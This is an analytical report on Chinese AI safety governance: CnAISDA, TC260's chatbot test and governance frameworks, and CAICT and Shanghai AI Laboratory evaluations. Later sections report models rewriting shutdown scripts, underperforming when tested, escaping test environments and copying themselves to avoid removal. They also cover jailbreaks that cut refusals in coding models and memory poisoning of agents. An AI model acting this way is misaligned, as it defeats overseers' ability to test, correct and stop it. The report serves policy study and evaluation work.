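The wording overlaps with the Paris document's request for early warnings. But Chinese officials use the same vocabulary for floods and epidemics, so they could easily have arrived at it without CnAISDA. The published summary did not mention general-purpose models, and much of it was about chips, data and industrial uses. DeepSeek's success that winter had given the leaders an obvious reason to study AI.

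Others besides the Tsinghua group were also warning about AI that spring. On 15 April, ten days before the session, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, that AI was increasing technological risks and that China needed better ways to assess and prevent them. In February, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, had argued in another Party-run journal that existential risks from AI belonged on the national security agenda. If the Politburo's concern had outside sources, any of these people could have been among them.

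The choice of lecturer is also some evidence against the idea that CnAISDA had influence with the leaders. Zheng Nanning, who addressed the session, is an expert in computer vision and computing hardware and has no known role in the association. He had rarely discussed large models in public. The leadership could have invited Yao, whom Xi had praised the year before, but it chose Zheng, who had a broader engineering background and a long Party record that included being a delegate to three Party congresses.

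Three months later, though, Zheng also gave a warning, telling the World AI Conference that AI was beginning to improve itself and that once it controlled its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI says he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether he told the Politburo the same thing in April. If he did, the Politburo heard the concern from someone outside the Tsinghua group, which would suggest that it was spreading among senior scientists rather than that CnAISDA had special access.

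### The World AI Conference in 2025 and 2026

The World AI Conference began in Shanghai in 2018, a year after China's first national AI plan. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how the conference has since shifted from local industrial policy to global governance as the country's ambitions have changed. Ministers and foreign scientists attend, and the premier has attended since 2024, so it is a good place for Chinese experts to be seen.

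Singer and colleagues had proposed the July 2025 conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI, but his main messages were close to those of the previous year. The conference also issued a global action plan that included proposals for shared safety testing and the exchange of information about threats, but the plan named no government body to carry them out.

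CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first time one of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also released an updated version of voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed in 2024.

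The scientists' dialogues took place in Shanghai the same week. Yao, Xue and Fu signed the resulting "Shanghai Consensus", which said that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. Before the conference, Yao had joined Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns about AI, at a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. This is a rare documented meeting between a member of the group and a top leader, but the official account contains only general remarks about balancing development and safety.

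In July 2026 Xi attended the conference in person for the first time (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026). He repeated the April 2025 language on monitoring, early warning and emergency response (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). He also called for keeping AI "always under human control", the same phrase, at least in English translation, that the norms from Xue's committee had used five years before.

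Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, wrote in a DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" of AI in particular. He had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January 2026. The lecturer that day was Yu Xiaohui, who had spoken at CnAISDA's plenary six months earlier and whose academy, CAICT, is a CnAISDA member. This is the closest link between CnAISDA and the leadership's language on control. But CAICT had advised ministries for years, so Yu would probably have been invited even if CnAISDA had never existed.

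Specialists disagreed about how much Xi's 2026 speech meant. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quotes a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". In the same collection, Alvin Graylin reports that people close to the regulators still use "safety" to mean security and control of information. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in China, and thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists has a better chance. They may both be right, since Triolo was writing about Xi's speech and the research community, and Graylin about regulators and companies.

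Xi's speech also had a foreign audience. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in the DigiChina forum that now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Beijing must engage with concerns other countries share to lead credibly abroad. This would explain the speech even if Xi had little personal interest in the subject. It explains the January session less well, because he was speaking to the Politburo, although officials knew they would publish a summary.

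### CnAISDA's work since

CnAISDA's best-documented event at the 2026 conference was a closed-door meeting on the evening of 18 July. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people came, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. He also presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role safety institutes should play.

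A state that wanted CnAISDA to give China a place in the international conversation would want meetings like this one. The same people also take part in that conversation as individuals, without CnAISDA. Yao and Xue sat with Bengio, Tegmark and other foreign scientists on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement on research priorities that grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026.

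CnAISDA may also have a rival for its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs predicted that the world AI organisation China was planning would replace CnAISDA as the country's main international vehicle for AI safety. Twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in July 2026, but its early programme consists mostly of training and other help for developing countries. Two days after the signing, CnAISDA was still hosting foreign delegations and describing itself as China's representative to the safety institutes. For now, it seems to have kept the diplomatic work on frontier risks.

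The association's influence is harder to find within China. In September 2026, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, a much less alarmed view than Yao's warning about elimination. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin called that month for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up quickly. His ministry, which has its own concerns about American models, is far more powerful than the association, which is a network of research institutes.

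The scientists have probably helped make loss of control over AI a respectable subject for Chinese officials. They did much of that work before 2025, through Xue's committee, the international dialogues and members' existing ties to ministries. CnAISDA gave its founders a title and a place to meet foreigners, but it still has no known authority to require Chinese companies to submit models for testing.

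## The regulator's standards committee and its AI safety framework

Unlike CnAISDA, the CAC can make companies test their models. TC260, the standards committee it oversees, decides what most of the tests contain. TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a long catalogue of AI risks and remedies that it has reissued every September since 2024. Companies, laboratories and universities help with the drafting, which gives them an unusually direct way to influence the regulator's work.

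### How TC260 makes a standard

TC260 belongs to the national standards system as well as to the CAC's network. The Standardization Administration, which is in charge of national standards, set up the committee, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). An institute under MIIT runs its secretariat. Its working groups bring together companies, universities, state laboratories and the technical bodies of several ministries.

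A national standard usually goes through four stages:

1. An organisation proposes the standard. A working group discusses it, and TC260 and the Standardization Administration decide whether to make it a project.
2. A lead organisation writes the draft with others. TC260 sometimes advertises for participants.
3. TC260 publishes the draft for comment, usually for about two months.
4. The drafters revise the text, experts review it, and the Standardization Administration approves and publishes it.

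A company can take part in the first three stages by suggesting the subject, sending an engineer to help write the text, and then commenting on it. It has fewer opportunities with a CAC regulation, which outsiders normally see only when the draft is nearly complete.

Most national standards are formally voluntary and have "GB/T" in their number, where the T stands for "recommended". TC260 can also issue technical documents and practice guides itself, which is quicker. The framework is one of these technical documents, as was the first version of the test that Chinese chatbots have to pass.

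Other bodies write AI standards too. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the CAC's Party office co-wrote, is a plan for standards across the whole AI industry. TC260 handles the standards on *anquan*.

### The security test for chatbots

The 2023 measures on generative AI required providers to keep illegal content out of their services but didn't specify how to measure success. TC260 did that in a technical document, TC260-003, which it published in draft in October 2023 and finished on 29 February 2024. It then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and keeps the same general design. The figures below are from the 2024 document. English translations usually call these "security" requirements, which is a better word than "safety" because most of the test concerns forbidden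 content.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, sex and age;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation;
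- two kinds of failure, inaccuracy and unreliability, which matter for services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, including 850 about discrimination or political and other prohibited content. The developer can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 of the 2,000.

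It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains legitimate questions on delicate subjects, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which the model should answer.

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
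| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

An invented chatbot, Heron, has training data that pass both checks, and it gives acceptable answers to 928 of the 1,000 main questions (92.8%), which is enough to pass. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, three more than it needs. But it fails for being too cautious, because it also refuses 24 of the 300 legitimate questions (8%), which is over the limit of 15 refusals.

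The engineers loosen Heron's filter and test it again. Heron now refuses only 12 legitimate questions, but it also refuses only 279 of the forbidden ones, or 93%, which is too few to pass. A company could pass either refusal test alone with a model that refuses everything or nothing. The same model has to pass both, so it needs a filter that can distinguish a history question from a political provocation.

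The main test is less strict. Its 90% pass mark applies to all the questions together, so a model can do very badly on one subject and still pass. If 20 of the 2,000 questions in the bank were about privacy, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. Heron could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point.

TC260-003 also tells providers to watch for longer-term dangers, such as models deceiving people or copying themselves, and for models helping users write malware or make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. A developer therefore has to show how its chatbot handles separatism but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

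The 90% threshold allows for some mistakes. In criticising the April 2023 draft, Wu Mengyi of Baidu and Cheng Ying of CAICT had argued that every model makes them. There is no evidence that their remarks led to these numbers, but someone who knew how models behave must have helped choose them.

The standard is voluntary in that no law directly requires companies to follow it. But the filing a chatbot needs before launch must include an assessment carried out under the standard, which makes it about as binding as a regulation for companies that want to launch one. TC260 can also revise the standard without going back to the seven agencies that signed the 2023 measures.

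### Three editions of the framework

TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, less than two months after the Third Plenum called for a system of AI *anquan* supervision. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) treated the framework as an early indication of what such a system might look like. The English text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), uses "safety" for *anquan*, while Xinhua's report that week called the document a "security governance" framework. Both words fit, because it covers risks from faulty chips and stolen data to a machine that turns against people.

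| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named bodies | TC260 | CNCERT organised the drafting; contributors include Alibaba and Huawei | Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre |
| Loss of control | An extreme possibility for future AI | A governing principle, with emergency controls | Also a present problem, with examples |
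| Catastrophic misuse | AI may help people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Terrorists may obtain it; developers should keep it out of training data | Calls for agreed norms on catastrophic risks |
| Open models | Little discussion | Flaws may spread; criminals may train malicious models | Weaknesses of open and closed models side by side |
| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | A separate category and a long appendix |

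The CAC guided all three editions, but the bodies named as drafters changed, and the CAC hasn't explained why. According to the CAC's announcement of the second edition, translated by Geopolitechs, CNCERT organised specialist institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text. CNCERT responds to cyberattacks, so it knows more than most bodies about how systems fail in practice. The notice of the third edition, carried by 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), instead names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute under the CAC, and the CAC's own centre for data and technology. It also mentions other, unnamed institutions and companies, so CNCERT may still have contributed.

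*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites the acknowledgements to the framework's second edition as evidence of a broad coalition of state technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies. The acknowledgements show who took part, but not what anyone argued for. Alibaba had an obvious interest in how the framework would treat open-weight models, yet no public record connects the company to any sentence in the text.

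#### Loss of control

The first edition treated loss of control as a remote danger. Even so, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called that edition's treatment of frontier risks "substantial". The second edition made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An appendix put human control first among the requirements for trustworthy AI, and the drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

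Two academics drew attention to this change in commentaries on the second edition. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the discussion of extreme risks was among the most important updates. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website. Commentators are unlikely to criticise the document in such pieces, but they can choose which part to call important, and the CAC was evidently comfortable with Wang's choice.

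TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a box on "unintended autonomous behaviour" that draws on industry reports. Some models had rewritten or disabled shutdown scripts to carry on with a task. Others had noticed they were being tested and deliberately done worse. Some had broken out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The drafters don't name the models or the companies that made them.

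The drafters add in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction exceed human control. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, gave a similar warning that July. But the drafters had plenty of newer material by 2026, and the box suggests that they were responding mainly to reported incidents rather than to any one Chinese scientist.

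Some of the wording came from China's top leadership. The third edition's principle on loss of control calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, almost exactly as Xi did at the same Politburo session. The third edition also calls AI innovation the "first priority" of governance, though the rest of the document is about risk.

#### Weapons and cyberattacks

The second edition goes into the most detail on weapons. It warns that extremists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from models that can look up documents as they answer, and it recommends keeping sensitive material in those fields out of training data. This only partly addresses the problem, because a model that searches outside sources can find material that was not in its training data.

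The third edition has a new category for AI's effects on cybersecurity, divided into three parts. The first is that attackers with little skill can now carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. The second is that defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may stop working. The third is that an agent with a legitimate task may attack a system that is in its way without being told to. This would have been hard to fit into the earlier editions, which dealt mostly with people misusing AI.

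#### Open models

Sheehan and Singer describe the second edition as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The drafters pointed out that a flaw in a popular model could spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". As a countermeasure, they recommended only that developers and others assess the spread of such flaws more thoroughly. Sheehan and Singer rightly found that unsatisfying, since an assessment prevents neither problem.

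The drafters are more even-handed in the third edition. They write that closed models have opaque rules, which the manufacturer sets alone and outsiders can hardly audit, but that users of open models can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. This comparison is accurate, and it suits Chinese companies that release open models because it presents the American alternative as having safety problems too. An interviewer for the state broadcaster said that the third edition sets "red lines" for people who download and use open models, according to a transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The document has no legal force, so any such line is advice unless another rule backs it.

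The third edition also lists a political risk to computing infrastructure, in which "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. Few foreign readers would expect to find this risk in a safety framework, but for officials worried about American restrictions, a chip shortage is a matter of *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

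#### Agents and jobs

Agents are the biggest addition to the third edition. The drafters sort the risks by the part of an agent that can go wrong: its identity and permissions, planning, use of tools or memory. For example, an attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory that affects its decisions weeks later. The appendix on managing these risks takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. The third edition also adds a category for robots and other machines with bodies, where a mistaken decision can injure someone.

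Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that actions in the virtual world now affect the physical one, and called this a structural change in governance. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Chinese regulation as a whole had shifted its focus that year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes.

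The drafters wrote much more bluntly about jobs in the second edition than in the first. In the first, they wrote vaguely that AI was changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". In the second, they acknowledged that the value of labour was falling and that demand for traditional labour would drop significantly. They also worried that people who rely on AI might lose the ability to learn and create independently. The third edition still lists effects on the structure of society among the "derivative" risks, which also include AI escaping human control.

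#### What developers are supposed to do

The first edition mostly set out principles. The second has more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, by Geopolitechs' count. For example, developers should keep the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies that deploy a model should check outside tools for vulnerabilities. The second edition also introduced a way to grade risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an analysis by SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes this grading as one of the two main changes.

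The third edition ties the countermeasures more closely to the grade. It also proposes regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new products under supervision with some room for error. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Chatbot developers already go through a similar process when they file with the CAC, so the proposal would extend a familiar procedure to more risks.

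### The new working group, WG9

Until 2026, TC260 handled AI mainly in a special group for emerging technologies, which also had to deal with subjects such as quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a working group for AI *anquan* alone, known as WG9. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the leaders are:

| Post | Name | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
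| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

CNCERT answers to the CAC, CAICT answers to MIIT, and foreign researchers generally believe the evaluation centre belongs to the MSS. If so, four parts of the government with an interest in AI security each have a vice-chair. No company has one, although companies can join the group. Zhou, the chair, directs a laboratory that both builds and tests models, so he will help write standards that may apply to its work. This problem is normal for standards committees, because the people who understand a technology usually have a stake in it.

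At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more practical:

- grading the risks of AI applications;
- assessing how mature a company's security practices are;
- services that imitate people;
- agents;
- guardrails, the filters and controls around a model;
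- data security and personal information.

The first list has no separate item for frontier risks, although work on agents and guardrails could cover some of them. The chair's opinion evidently wasn't enough to get one added.

TC260 followed this with a 90-page report on agents, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, starting with a basic security framework for agents. Most of the threats are everyday, such as leaked data or an agent using a tool without permission, but the report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The report and the framework's third edition both examine how agents plan, remember and act, which suggests that the same research informed both. The official notice of the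 third edition doesn't mention WG9.

Concordia AI, which wants China to pay more attention to frontier risks, has joined WG9 and can therefore comment on drafts from inside the committee. It is also one of the main English-language sources on WG9's work, so its membership is relevant when weighing its claim that the group's creation is a sign that AI safety has become a higher priority.

### Does the framework bind anyone?

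The framework is voluntary. It contains no penalties, and a company can't lose a licence for ignoring it. China Daily reported Wen Yuheng's view that it serves as a benchmark officials may use to judge a company's conduct. That seems likely, but no regulator is known to have punished a company on the basis of the framework. The standards and guides that came after it are better evidence of its influence.

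| Subject in the framework | What TC260 did next | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Standards as a whole | Published a plan of current and future standards in January 2025 | Plan not updated by April 2026 |
| Labels on AI-made material | Wrote a mandatory standard | In force since September 2025 |
| Emergency response | Issued a practice guide on 22 September 2025 | Voluntary |
| Grading of risks | Invited organisations to help write a standard ten days after version 2.0 | Still a priority in April 2026 |
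| Agents | Proposed eight standards and drafted a guide to the OpenClaw agent | In preparation |
| Biological weapons and loss of control | No dedicated standard is known | Mostly principles and advice |

Sheehan and Singer argue from the early part of this record that the framework is mainly a domestic plan for future standards. They compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the American standards agency, NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster. They also note that the CAC released it during China's cybersecurity week, a thoroughly domestic event, although it came with an English translation and a reference to China's global initiative on AI. The third edition appeared at the same event, again in two languages, and names the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum for international work, so it was probably meant for both domestic and foreign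 audiences.

The framework didn't cause everything in the table, and in some cases it seems to have gathered together work that was already under way. TC260 published its draft standard on labels five days after the first edition came out, so work on it must have begun earlier, and the CAC had required some labels since the deepfake rules. The chatbot test, the most consequential standard, is older than the framework. The emergency guide was a response to a request Xi made in April 2025, before the second edition existed.

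The guide to emergencies is another case of a standard covering less than the framework. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and tells companies to form response teams, hold drills and report significant incidents to regulators. The most severe level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. But AI Safety in China found only brief references to cyberattacks that use AI, and nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. The second edition of the framework, released a week earlier, had covered all of these.

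The framework most plausibly influenced the work on grading and agents. Within days of publishing the grading principles, TC260 invited organisations to draft the grading standard, and the framework's third edition sets out a detailed scheme for agents that future standards can follow. But the grading standard was still unfinished seven months after the invitation. A specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 thought that officials had put AI safety up for discussion without having "made up their mind" about it, which would explain why the subjects closest to the CAC's older work have moved fastest.

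Wang Zhiwei, a section head at the CAC centre that helped draft the third edition, told the state broadcaster that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails in models.

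## Institutes that test models: CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Two state-backed institutes already do some of the testing that Wang Zhiwei found lacking. CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, mostly tests Chinese products for faults that could cause harm now. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests Chinese and foreign models for signs that they could contribute to a catastrophe. Both institutes belong to CnAISDA, and each has a senior figure among the leaders of WG9. This puts them in a good position to get their findings into China's standards, though it is much harder to show that they have done so.

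### CAICT and its industry alliance

CAICT advises MIIT and the CAC, helps write standards, and tests and certifies companies' products. These jobs support each other, because its staff learn things about the models from testing that few officials know, and its closeness to officials makes its certificates worth having. They also create a conflict of interest, because CAICT benefits from rules that make companies want certificates. Nobody has shown that this distorts its advice, but much of that advice is private, so it would be hard to tell.

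CAICT's staff also write with officials. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, discusses a CAICT report by four authors from CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. They cited a German study of ways to get round models' safeguards and Stanford University's annual AI index, so foreign research evidently reaches officials this way.

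The AIIA gives CAICT access to companies. In 2021 the alliance had ten working groups, on subjects such as regulation and intellectual property. It is nominally "driven by the market and dominated by companies", but Luong and Arnold thought it reasonable to assume that it follows the government's priorities when they differ from industry's. For example, the alliance wanted neutral bodies such as itself, rather than individual companies, to lead the setting of standards for AI chips.

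Members could also get money through the alliance. When iDeepWise, a small AI company, won its medical competition in 2018, the company received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and an investment of 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund. Young companies therefore had a financial reason to take part in the alliance's activities, whatever they thought of them.

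### Why CAICT ranked loss of control fairly low

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI *anquan*, which ChinAI translates as "safety/security". The report covers both meanings, from data leaks to machines that escape human control. CAICT proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI summarised the results:

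| Priority | What CAICT put there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that current systems already pose (no examples given) | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
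| Low | Uses still at an experimental stage, or threats with a narrow reach | Limited harm so far |

AGI usually means a future AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. By tying loss of control to AGI, CAICT made it a distant problem almost by definition. Under this method, a catastrophe that has never happened will rank below routine data leaks until the technology to cause it exists. The method is sensible for an institute deciding which products to test this year, but it works for catastrophic risks only if there is a clear warning first. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

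The ranking may also be out of date. Ten months later, TC260 listed cases of models that had disabled shutdown scripts or broken out of test environments. These incidents did not require AGI. If CAICT counted them as a mild form of loss of control, its own method would presumably give the risk a higher priority.

CAICT left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly warned about them that July. CAICT noted that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and models' malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values.

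### Fifteen coding models

Alongside the report, CAICT published the full results of tests it had run in July 2025 on 15 open-source models that write software. Nine were Alibaba's, four were Z.AI's and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT tested whether the models made mistakes and whether they would help an attacker with three kinds of task:

- **Writing code from a description.** People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
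- **Rewriting existing code.** The models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time.
- **Explaining code.** The models made errors, but CAICT thought this ability less useful to an attacker.

CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium and three as low. It put the last in a category called "controllable risk".

A success rate of nearly one in three is high for people without expertise, but it doesn't show how much the models helped, because some of those people might have found working attack code online. Neither Concordia AI nor ChinAI mentions a comparison group. The refusal rates also make the models look safer than they are, since anyone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing.

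Most of the results are anonymous, as Ding points out in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity probably helps CAICT persuade companies to cooperate, but it also means customers can't avoid the worst models and journalists can't embarrass the companies that made them.

CAICT also still tests models for content security. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk", presumably because a filter that checks only the final answer would miss it.

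### The 2026 tests and a second benchmark from MIIT

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. The tests covered some ambitious subjects, including whether models showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for early 2025 covered only hallucination. Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew the criticism when he found its coding tests. He considered it the most regularly updated of three Chinese benchmarks he had reviewed, partly because the AIIA brings in companies to take part.

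For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned to test their products in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The round has five categories: models, platforms for building them, applications, AI used for security work, and infrastructure. The tests Ding highlights include some for coding models, AI smartphones and automated checks of agents, but none for power-seeking. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register, so readers can't learn much about the industry as a whole from a list of certified products.

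In July 2026 another body under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began work on its own benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. Applications closed the day after the notice came out, so the centre may already have had some participants in mind.

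The centre's benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine automated attacks with human checks to look for 31 risks in five categories. TC260's security test for chatbots also covers 31 risks in five categories, and the centre probably took its list from there. If so, the new benchmark will mainly help companies prepare for a test they already have to pass. The centre said that existing frameworks don't meet the need. It didn't single out CAICT's benchmark, but the two institutes report to the same ministry and will now offer overlapping tests to the same companies.

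### The Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory works from what it calls the "AI-45° Law", the principle that AI's safety should improve at the same rate as its capability. The name refers to a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. The principle is a goal rather than a scientific law, and it is hard to apply because there is no common unit for measuring safety and capability.

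The framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI is more specific. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. The two lines create three zones:

- **Green:** developers can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** they should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it and how.
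- **Red:** they should suspend development, release or both until they have reduced the risk.

To decide what to test, the researchers describe an environment, a source of the threat and the capabilities the threat would require. In one cyber test, the model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The environment is an isolated computer with hacking tools and internet access. The source of the threat is a person with some knowledge of hacking who wants to work faster. The capabilities required are security skills and general abilities such as coding.

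The laboratory published its first results in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested 18 models, of which eight were Chinese, nine American and one French.

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| AI research outside human control | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
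| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | Not rated |

No model reached a red zone. The result on weapons is limited evidence, because the researchers tested only models' knowledge of hazardous substances and their ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. Building a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The researchers acknowledged that they would have to study the threat in more detail before drawing stronger conclusions.

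The result on persuasion shows a problem with the framework. Developers are supposed to control the release of a model in the yellow zone, but 13 of the 18 models were already open for anyone to download. The laboratory tested them after release, when that advice was of little use. It also found that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion, so safety was not keeping up with capability as the 45-degree line requires.

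### The 2026 update

In February 2026, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, is a co-author. The update covered five of the seven risk areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical weapons. Its summary table no longer gives zones, so it is hard to tell whether models had moved closer to the red lines.

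One new experiment tested whether a model would copy itself to avoid a shutdown. The researchers put each model in charge of an online service and told it to keep the service available. An automatic process then kept removing copies of the service. A model could start more copies in the same place, where the process would remove them too, or set up a separate deployment that the process did not affect. The table shows selected results.

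| Model | Started a new copy | Moved the service successfully | Made more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues found Gemini's behaviour the most alarming because it used far more resources than it needed and usually failed anyway. They describe "survival-driven behaviors", but the models had instructions to keep the service running and were arguably just following them. The experiment is better evidence that a model can copy itself, and may do so recklessly, than that it has any drive to survive. The results cover only models from the 2025 set, not the 13 newer ones.

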